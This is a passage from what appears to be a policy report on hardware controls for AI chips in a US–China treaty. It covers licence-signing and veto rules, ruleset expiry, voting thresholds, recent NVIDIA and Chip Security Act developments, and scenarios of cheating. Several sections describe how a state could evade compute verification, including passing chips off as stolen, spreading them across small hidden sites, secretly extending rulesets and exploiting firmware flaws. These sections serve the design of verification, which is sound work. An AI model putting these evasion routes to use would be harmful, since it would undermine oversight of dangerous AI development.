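
| Who must sign the licence | Can Washington alone stop the chip? | Can Beijing alone stop the chip? | Can Washington alone keep it running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state | No | No | Yes |
| Both states | Yes | Yes | No |
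| Washington only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beijing only | No | Yes | No |

For a Chinese chip, the two capitals change places.

If either signature is enough to license a chip, Beijing cannot stop an American chip by withholding its own, because Washington can always issue the licence itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest the same rule for a larger group of major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused to license it. But neither state can restrain the other this way, and Washington could license a forbidden training run on its own chips. Washington would also struggle to cut off an American company, which could ask Beijing for a licence. The rule is useful mainly against people whom both governments want to stop, such as a criminal group with stolen chips.

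If both states must sign, either can shut down every governed chip in both countries. A state could approve its own chips and refuse the rival's, but the rival would probably do the same, and soon neither side's chips would run. Aarne and Petrie list a mutual veto over computing among the ways to preserve a balance of power. They don't expect states to use it regularly. It would be meant to give a state that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology, so the leader has the most to lose from it.

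In the third arrangement, each state licenses only the chips on its own territory. This gives a government more power over its own companies and none over the rival's. It could also discourage smuggling if the factory fixes which government's key a chip accepts, because a chip made for use in America would still need an American licence after reaching China. If the required key instead depended on the chip's location, a smuggler could apply for a Chinese licence.

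The fourth arrangement lets the rival alone decide. Scher and Thiergart mention a similar arrangement, in which a regulator or the counterparty to the agreement signs a licence.

A state that can license its own chips can also secretly license chips it claims to have lost. To reassure its rival, it would have to prove that it had issued no licence for them. Petrie and colleagues note that a state can easily prove it has issued a licence by showing it, but that proving it hasn't issued one is technically harder. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about updates, and think the proof would probably need evidence from every device that contains the private key. When both states must sign each licence, Beijing doesn't need this proof, because it knows which licences it has signed.

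The signing rule also affects what happens if somebody steals or destroys a key. Suppose each state's key has a 2% chance of being stolen each year and a 2% chance of being destroyed. If either signature is enough, a thief needs only one key to forge licences, and the chance of that is about 4% a year. If both states must sign, the thief needs both keys, and the chance falls to 0.04%. But losing either key to destruction would then stop all the chips, and the chance of that is about 4%. With three keys and a rule that any two must sign, the chance of forged licences and the chance of a shutdown are each about 0.12%. The two rival states would still have to agree on who holds the third key, and that party would decide whenever they disagreed.

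### When a signatory does not answer

States could also require joint signatures for individual training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this among the features a group of chip-producing states could require. Ansari compares it to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He rates it speculative because nobody has built a prototype and several basic questions remain open, including what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

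A chip that enforces the rule by itself has to treat a signatory's silence as a refusal. The owner controls which messages reach the chip, so the chip can't distinguish a silent signatory from one whose objection the owner has blocked. If silence counted as consent after, say, 30 days, an owner could approve his own training run by disconnecting the chip from the network and waiting. A third party could certify that the signatory had received the request and ignored it, but this would give the third party some control over the chips.

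### Who signs a change to the rules

The two states also need a signing rule for changes to the ruleset, and its effect depends on whether the current rules expire.

| Who must sign a change | If the current rules never expire | If the current rules expire |
|---|---|---|
| Either state | Each can loosen the rules on its own chips | Each can loosen or renew the rules on its own chips |
| Both states | Neither can change the rules alone | Either can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign |

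A rule that accepts either state's signature does little to preserve the deal. If Beijing signed a stricter ruleset, American owners could ignore it and install a looser one signed by Washington.

Requiring both signatures prevents this. As long as the current rules never expire, every chip keeps working as before if one state refuses to sign. But owners can also ignore a stricter ruleset that both states have signed. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of this in which a state delays an agreed update until everyone else has installed it. Because the other chips can't go back to the old version, that state is then the only one still able to break the new rules.

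Giving each ruleset an expiry date forces owners to update, but it also means that a rival able to block changes could shut chips down, even without a licence-issuing key. This would be less selective than withholding a licence from one chip, because an expired ruleset stops the chips on both sides.

That makes the threat less credible, but the two sides might not suffer equally. A state with few governed chips, or with many older chips outside the scheme, would lose less in a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could refuse to sign the next update and keep computing while everyone else's chips locked.

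### Approvers and update lifetimes

The idea of combining joint signatures with forced updates dates from 2024, when a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposed firmware that several parties would control together and renew through periodic broadcasts. The longer report that Petrie and colleagues published the same month suggested requiring an update about every three months and having chips stop working if they missed one. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie developed this into a fuller scheme.

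1. The agreement names a small number of approvers, meaning states or blocs whose signatures an update needs. The manufacturer puts their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly.
2. The chips accept a new ruleset or firmware version only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, which the chip measures with an internal clock.
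4. If the owner has not installed a new update by then, the chip locks or falls back to a baseline ruleset, the minimum that it always allows.
5. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

The unanimity rule in step 2 protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but makes new rules hard to pass. Aarne and Petrie note that the most risk-tolerant approver effectively decides how strict the rules can be, and that a larger group will probably include a more risk-tolerant one. If each approver independently had a 90% chance of accepting a new rule, two approvers would both accept it 81% of the time, but ten would all accept it 35% of the time. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver.

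The lifetime determines how long an owner can ignore a new rule. Aarne and Petrie would start with a lifetime of perhaps one month, so that fixes for early bugs spread quickly, then lengthen it as the firmware became more reliable. If AI development sped up, the approvers could shorten it again.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad suggests that rules might change every 10 minutes to allow an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. An unwilling owner could keep new rules from reaching his chips, so each set of rules would have to expire after about 10 minutes. That would require more than 52,000 renewals a year, so the approvers would need to automate their signatures. A software fault or a sudden refusal would stop the chips almost at once. With a three-month lifetime, the approvers would usually have weeks to settle a dispute.

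Davidad also says that the governing authority should have no secret way to shut a chip down, only disclosed policies. An expiry date satisfies this condition because every owner knows the date in advance, but a rival can still use it for coercion.

### Hostages and secret extensions

Without the extensions in step 5, any approver could threaten to shut down the chips by refusing to sign as the expiry date approached. With three-month lifetimes, it could do this four times a year. Extensions remove most of this power because the other approvers can keep the old rules in force while negotiations continue. A single approver can still block new rules, but it can't shut down the chips.

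This remedy is harder to apply with only two approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. If an extension needs a majority, either state can still shut everything down by refusing. To avoid this, Washington and Beijing would have to let either state extend the rules alone.

If one state's signature were enough to extend a ruleset, that state could do so secretly. Suppose both states sign an update that lowers the limit on a training run from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Washington then secretly extends the old rules and uses them in one data centre. The chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

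Let n be the number of approvers and e the number whose signatures an extension needs. A group of e approvers can extend the rules secretly. To block every extension, a group has to leave fewer than e approvers outside it, so it needs n − e + 1 members. The two group sizes add up to n + 1, so raising e makes the first abuse harder and the second easier, while lowering e does the reverse.

| Approvers and extension rule | Approvers needed for a secret extension | Approvers needed to hold the system hostage |
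|---|---|---|
| Two, either can extend | 1 | 2 |
| Two, both must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three, majority can extend | 2 | 2 |
| Five, majority can extend | 3 | 3 |

Aarne and Petrie point out that with three approvers and a majority rule, two could still collude and make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome this leverage if a group used it to win higher safety standards or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

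Attestation could also catch secret extensions. Each chip would report which ruleset it was running, and rollback protection would stop the owner from returning to the old ruleset after the report. But a state could claim some of its chips were lost in transit, then run them in a hidden data centre under the extended rules.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers and dates everything it signs. If Washington's device had already signed the new rules for April to June, it would not sign an extension of the old ones for the same months. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Backups would be one difficulty, because a second device with the same key would need a record of what the first had signed. A copy of the key outside these devices would defeat the scheme.

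A more radical option is to accept the veto as a useful part of the deal. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that AI development could threaten everyone, so it should continue only while all the major powers consent. They think this would be easier if the veto covered only research chips, while chips that run finished models stayed on a baseline ruleset. Public services could then continue during a dispute, if the hardware could reliably keep research off those chips.

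### How many votes block a rule?

A larger agreement could replace the approvers with a vote. Suppose there are n votes and a new rule needs k of them. A state that holds b votes can block the rule if the remaining n − b votes are too few to pass it:

n − b < k, so b > n − k.

If a rule needs k votes out of n to pass, a state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block it. If it needs five votes out of seven, the state needs 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. Two votes are not enough, because the other five can still pass the rule.

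Aarne and Petrie write that when new rules need signatures from k of n approvers, a state needs at least n − k votes to block them. The correct minimum is n − k + 1, which fits their own example of three approvers. If an extension needs two of the three signatures, blocking it takes 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 approvers.

A state without enough votes to block a rule takes a serious risk, because the others could throttle a type of chip that it mainly uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a blocking share. If the United States and China each held three of the seven votes, no rule could pass without both of them, and together they would have six votes, one more than the five needed. The seventh vote would never affect the result, so in practice this would be the same as requiring both states to sign.

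Some states might still accept the risk of being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state unsure whether it would ever be the isolated one might value the chance to restrain another state that had become too powerful.

The parties also need to protect the voting rule, since an update can change who approves later updates. Under a five-of-seven rule, five voters could remove the other two from the list and then write whatever rules they liked. Davidad calls for a separate "quorum to change the quorum". That quorum would have to be unanimous to protect a state with a single vote. Ordinary changes could need less agreement. Petrie and Aarne suggest a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a range the parties have already fixed.

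A state with a fair share of the votes can use them to coerce others if the rules expire. If changing the rules takes five of the seven votes, a state with three can block changes but cannot stop any chips as long as the current rules last indefinitely. If the rules expire and extending them also takes five votes, the same state can shut down every chip in the scheme by refusing an extension. A key in Beijing could therefore be harmless to American owners or give Beijing power over all their chips, depending on how many others must sign and what the chips do when no one signs.

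## What have Washington and Beijing accepted or refused so far?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has held keys to the other's AI chips, so nobody has seen how either would react if its rival did. The closest evidence comes from American chips sold abroad. American officials and NVIDIA decide what those chips should report and who reads the reports, and Chinese officials decide whether to accept that.

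### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's internet, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator complained that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking and location features. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. It told the company to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents.

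The regulator complained about reporting and disabling together. It mentioned tracking and location twice and remote shutdown once, and the American proposal it cited covered only tracking and location. Leaving out the off-switch would therefore not have addressed the whole complaint. It might still have addressed the most serious part, since the regulator did not say how it would treat a chip that could only report its location.

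The timing of the summons leaves some doubt about the motive. In April 2025 Washington required an export licence for the H20, and NVIDIA expected to write off up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July the company announced that sales would resume, and the summons followed before the end of the month. A regulator with a real security concern would want answers before the chips reached Chinese data centres, but a regulator that wanted buyers to choose Chinese chips would also have acted then.

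### What Chinese buyers have taken

Around November 2025, Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), which relays a report from the technology site The Next Web. The aim was to support domestic suppliers. The ban would also cover chips with no reporting functions, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's position on keys.

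Sales of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, are just as hard to interpret. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* reports that the US Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Chinese firms may have bought far fewer than Washington approved. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region between August and October 2026, but that NVIDIA has since said it stopped selling the H200 there. Eastland does not say why, so the cause could be American pressure, Chinese reluctance or both.

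The sales offer some evidence about whether Chinese buyers would accept permanent limits. Chinese customers spent billions on chips weaker than the ones Americans could buy. Those sales came after Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that the company could not degrade the chips it sold to China because Chinese buyers would not accept it (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, The Japan News, 2025). Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and the sales suggest that he was exaggerating. A chip's lower speed resembles a fixed-function rule in one respect, because no key holder can reduce it further after delivery. But these buyers had no better legal option from NVIDIA, and their American competitors did not face the same limit.

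### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that annoyed the Cyberspace Administration was probably the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties backed a matching bill in the House. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the smuggling the bill is meant to stop. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the government to explore location checks for advanced chips.

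The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. It can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reads this as letting the department choose from about four options. On that reading, the department could carry out the law without using keys.

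Rehman objects that the audits are required only periodically. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits. A remote location check largely avoids this problem because the verifier can send a challenge at any time.

The bill would also require chipmakers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

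The location and disclosure duties are both kinds of reporting. Transformer points out that the Act does not require a kill switch or a backdoor. The study is more open-ended, because stopping a thief from using a chip would require some control over the chip itself. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what the department will recommend.

The reporting would also go only one way, because the bill covers chips that companies export or move around abroad. A chip in Ohio would not have to report. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, as wanting every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

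By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes two other measures in the same package.

| Measure | What it would do | Power over hardware already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect diverted chips | Reporting |
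| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese firms' remote access to chips elsewhere | Can cut off a remote user, but does not disable the chip |
| Match Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment | Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines |

If all three become law, most of the new chips that report their location to Americans will be in third countries, because few if any will legally be in China.

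The Match Act's servicing rule comes closest in the package to a key that can be used for enforcement. A chipmaking machine will presumably work less and less well without maintenance, much as a chip slows down when its licence expires. Washington could therefore weaken a factory in China by refusing permission to service its machines, without any switch inside them. An earlier draft would have banned servicing outright. The current version is softer, but it lets American officials decide each time a company applies.

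### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA responded to the Chinese regulator's questions by stating publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and that both would be bad ideas. One security argument against them is that a thief could use a stolen stop-command key to shut chips down. Transformer also describes a commercial motive, saying that NVIDIA treats backdoors and tracking as the same problem because either could make it lose foreign customers' trust and some of its market share.

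Supporters of location checks reply that reporting does not need an off-switch. As Transformer notes, the signal-delay check described earlier works without one and does not expose the data a chip is processing.

The supporters are right about the engineering, but their answer to the commercial worry is weaker. The Cyberspace Administration objected to tracking as well as shutdown, and a customer cannot easily prove that a chip that only reports has no hidden lock. Chinese owners of restricted chips also have reason to dislike monitoring because it can reveal who has them. In October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, an exposed monitoring tool led to a report linking 32 of NVIDIA's export-restricted B300 GPUs to China Telecom. Some opponents of the bill also fear that compulsory tracking would push foreign buyers towards Huawei, although Transformer notes that Huawei's chips remain far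 behind American ones in quality and scale.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also argued that tracking might not work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill and has an interest in making it look practical, but the company's decisions soon supported his account.

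### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026 as a free, optional service. By early November, NVIDIA was requiring it for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing Bloomberg. On 30 November, NVIDIA extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States.

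Congress had not forced NVIDIA to do this, because the Chip Security Act was not yet law. But the company announced its decision a day before Huang's first interview with House members, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), and it designed the requirement to support the Commerce Department's audits. A cloud company in Malaysia will in effect have to help American officials audit it. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

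NVIDIA has expanded reporting without adding a way to disable its chips. Exame reports that when the company presented Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its GPUs have no remote off-switch. This is some evidence that a company can greatly expand reporting and still refuse to build a disabling mechanism. However, an optional report became a condition of doing business in less than seven months, which might worry a state considering a voluntary reporting scheme.

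### The December hearings

Over the next three days, members of Congress questioned Huang and Tim Teter, NVIDIA's general counsel. Many questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities are investigating for allegedly diverting chips to China, and about Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang publicly acknowledged on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA's chips into China. He said NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

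Huang testified that some Megaspeed employees had not wanted NVIDIA's representatives to examine the company's systems during a visit, and that NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The ban could stop new sales but could not affect chips that Megaspeed already had. Warren referred to reports that Megaspeed's chips had appeared illegally in data centres, including a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A licence-issuing key would have given NVIDIA a way to stop those chips, if the reports are true, but it would also have confirmed the Cyberspace Administration's suspicions.

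Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang's prepared testimony listed Fleet Intelligence among the improvements NVIDIA was making. Lawmakers were not reassured. Scott asked whether the country could entrust its most sensitive technology to such companies "without perpetual oversight". House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast said after the closed sessions that NVIDIA's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

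Chinese regulators suspect that NVIDIA builds tools for Washington into its chips, and American lawmakers suspect that it was careless about letting China have those chips. A treaty that left the certifying keys with NVIDIA alone would depend on a company that neither government fully trusts.

### Cutting off computing without a key

Washington can also deny Chinese firms computing power without controlling the chips, because many of them rent American accelerators in other countries. In Johor, a data-centre hub in Malaysia, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

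On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring overseas data centres with customers in China and certain other countries to identify who is using their chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to follow the rule, even though nobody can switch off the chips it already has.

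Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Earlier that month, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about a Financial Times story that NVIDIA was telling cloud providers to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business on new contracts. She said she was not aware of it but hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment". NVIDIA did not confirm the story.

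In November, Chinese officials objected to losing the use of American chips outside China. In the H20 summons, they had objected to what an American chip might do inside China. Like most buyers, Beijing would like access to the chips without American control over them, so the two positions are consistent.

### The AI dialogue

The two governments have agreed to exchange some information about AI, but it will come from officials, not from chips. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for more transparency between the two leading AI powers in September 2026. The proposal then was a system for each side to alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would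 hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Through such a channel, each government would learn only what the other chose to tell it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even for this, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. Attestation would go much further, because the rival could check the reports for itself.

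The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results in September may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, which would mean shared keys are a long way off.

On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun. Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen eight days later. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to Head Topics, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the official Chinese summary mentioned AI chips. Neither government appears to have published a result from the November round in English by early December.

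### Why one-sided controls are a poor test

In all these disputes over chips, the seller's side wanted to monitor or restrict hardware abroad without offering similar visibility into its own. Beijing's objections therefore don't show whether it would reject every foreign report about its chips or accept such reports if Washington supplied the same in return.

The H20 summons is weak evidence about whether Beijing rejects all such reports or would accept some, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, and expects a state that rejects all such reports to summon NVIDIA 90% of the time and a state that would accept some to do so 80% of the time. After the summons, the probability that Beijing rejects them all is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%, up from 50%.

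Beijing's response to a reciprocal offer, such as one letting each state check the location of a hundred of the other's chips, would be more informative. If the first kind of state would refuse 90% of the time and the second 30%, a refusal would raise the observer's estimate that Beijing is the first kind from 50% to 75% (0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15)).

American support for location checks is an even weaker guide to what Washington would accept, because senators who vote to tag exported chips give Beijing nothing. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and a list of American accelerators and their locations would help a rival measure that lead.

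These disputes were also all about American chips. Under a reciprocal deal, Huawei's accelerators would have to report too, and Washington would check the reports. Beijing's reaction to a foreign company's chip is a poor guide to how it would respond to American checks on Chinese chips.

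## What happens under each design when a party breaks the agreement?

Suppose the United States and China each declare a million AI chips and agree to ban training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. Months later, 20,000 American chips stop reporting. The United States says thieves stole them during a move between data centres. China suspects they are in a hidden building, carrying out a banned training run.

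If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. Over 90 days, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the limit. The design determines how much of this a cheating owner could use.

### Twenty thousand missing chips

With attestation-only keys, Beijing learns which chips have stopped reporting but can't disable them. A forbidden run could reach the limit in 14 and a half days. Beijing would have that long to demand an inspection, threaten a response or start a run of its own.

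Suppose that each chip also needs a licence signed by Beijing, and that expiry dates fall evenly across the licence period. If Beijing stops signing on the day the chips stop reporting, 90-day licences will last another 45 days on average. That allows 3 × 10²⁵ operations, half the original total but three times the limit. Few chips stop in the first two weeks, so the run reaches the limit on day 16, less than two days later than it would without licences. With 7-day licences, the chips complete only 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the limit.

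A fixed-function design that keeps chips in groups of sixteen would divide the missing chips into 1,250 groups, each able to perform about 5 × 10²² operations in 90 days. Together the groups could still do 6 × 10²⁵ operations of inference, including the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning, but they could not easily combine for a conventional training run.

| Design | Operations available for one run in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
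|---|---|---|
| Attestation-only | 6 × 10²⁵ | 14.5 days |
| 90-day licences, not renewed | 3 × 10²⁵ | 16 days |
| 7-day licences, not renewed | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Never |
| Working limit of sixteen chips | 5 × 10²² | About 50 years |

The last three rows assume that the owner can't bypass the hardware's restrictions. Missing chips are the most exposed to tampering because inspectors can't examine them. If engineers got past the licence check or the group limit, the chips could do as much as those in the first row. If the fixed-function chips sent no reports, Beijing might not know that any were missing.

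The treaty's limit on training matters as much as the design. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed agreements whose outright bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, even 7-day licences would fail, because the missing chips would reach the limit in under two days. The same chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁷, even with nothing to slow them down.

### Theft or cheating?

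A state can pass off hidden chips as lost only if chips sometimes do get lost. Aarne and Petrie note that reducing the normal rate of loss would therefore solve much of the problem.

That rate seems high for today's supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites reporting that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under American investigation, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs. When NVIDIA checked the company's sites, it counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The gap is two and a half times as large as the one in the invented case, although nobody has proved where those chips went.

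Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Washington's missing chips are 2% of its declared fleet, so a claim that they were stolen would be hard to dismiss.

A treaty could make it harder for a state to hide chips by claiming that they had failed. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and having each device log when it is on or off, so that owners have to explain any gaps in the logs. Without these rules, if 3% of a million chips normally failed each year, a state could hide 20,000 in a year by claiming that 5% had failed. If it had to hand in the broken chips, it would have to claim instead that the 20,000 had been lost or stolen.

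Beijing could also look for the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 20,000 in one place would need about 24. A site that size would stand out if its owner made no effort to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a program that recognised data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

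A careful owner could therefore divide the chips among twenty sites of 1,000 chips each. Each site would need little more than a megawatt and could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. The sites would have to train a model together over ordinary long-distance links, which the methods described earlier make easier.

A state could also use one large hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide a training run using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea. But large runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which would be extremely difficult underwater.

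People may reveal a secret project before anyone detects its buildings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. The rewards would be modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also recommends short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members the right to request such inspections, but none has done so.

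Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It may also be too slow, since Beijing has about two weeks before the run reaches the limit.

### Chips outside the regime

When a governed chip disappears, the rival can see that it has stopped reporting. Chips built before the treaty never reported, so a state could fill a secret data centre with 20,000 of them without the reporting system detecting it. The rival also couldn't disable these chips by withholding a licence, or rely on built-in limits to restrict their use.

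Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, then recall some of the chips to add the new hardware. They expect good coverage because a few companies own most of the chips. But they concede that it would be very hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, since a government could make companies falsify their records.

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the work of controlling AI hardware into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It concludes that finding hidden chips will become unmanageable first as dangerous training requires less computing power. Inspectors can watch a known chip no matter how low the limit on computing power is, and only a handful of factories can make advanced chips, but hidden sites get harder to find as they get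 smaller.

The table shows how many H100s an owner would need to reach various limits in 90 days.

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 90 days | Chance of hiding them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | Very poor |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Poor, but possible with deliberate concealment |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Fair, since satellites may miss a site of this size |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | Good, since they fit in four shipping containers |

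The first row is consistent with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide. The other rows rely on *How to Catch a GPU*, whose figure for what satellites can detect comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Nobody knows how many chips are already unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could probably trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million. The largest hidden cluster could then contain at most roughly a million chips, which is far more than a training run of 10²⁵ operations needs.

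Research could continue on even less computing power. Scher cites a study of the improvements behind two leading language models, which found that about half of the improvements had required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. Researchers working in secret could therefore keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires, although many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

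Aarne and Petrie are less worried about this. They argue that whoever has the most computing power will also have the best models and can use them to defend against weaker ones, so a treaty needs to govern only the frontier. Their argument is reasonable for threats such as hacking, where defenders can use AI too, but less convincing if a weaker model could cause a disaster that better models could not prevent.

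### Open withdrawal

A state might also leave the agreement openly. Under an attestation-only deal, it would stop sending reports and use its whole fleet. A million chips perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so with perfect coordination they could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days.

The rival could do the same as soon as it noticed the breach, since its chips would be unrestricted too. Neither side would get much of a head start, but both would be racing at full speed almost at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a collapse could set off a rush into the kinds of development the deal had banned.

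Licences would slow the agreement's collapse if each side's chips needed the other's signature. Both governments would probably stop signing, and both fleets would gradually shut down as their licences expired. But a million chips with 90-day licences could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations before the last one stopped. With 7-day licences they could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is 12 times the limit. Licences short enough to keep 20,000 missing chips under the limit would therefore not keep a whole fleet under it.

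Once the licences ran out, the state with more old or secret chips would have the advantage, as in the signing disputes described earlier.

A working fixed-function limit would hold longest. The departing state would have to break into its chips or replace them, and Aarne and Petrie expect building replacements to take long enough for others to react. If the state produced unrestricted chips fast enough to expand its fleet 2.3-fold a year, the growth rate cited earlier for NVIDIA hardware, it would have the equivalent of a second million chips in about ten months.

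The parties could make withdrawal even harder by spreading chip production across several countries. Aarne and Petrie note that no state can currently make the most advanced chips by itself.

### A secret bypass by one side

If only one state finds a way around the hardware, the rule can end up binding only the state that still complies. Suppose Beijing finds a firmware flaw and uses it on 200,000 of its own chips, and Washington learns of this from an informant 30 days later.

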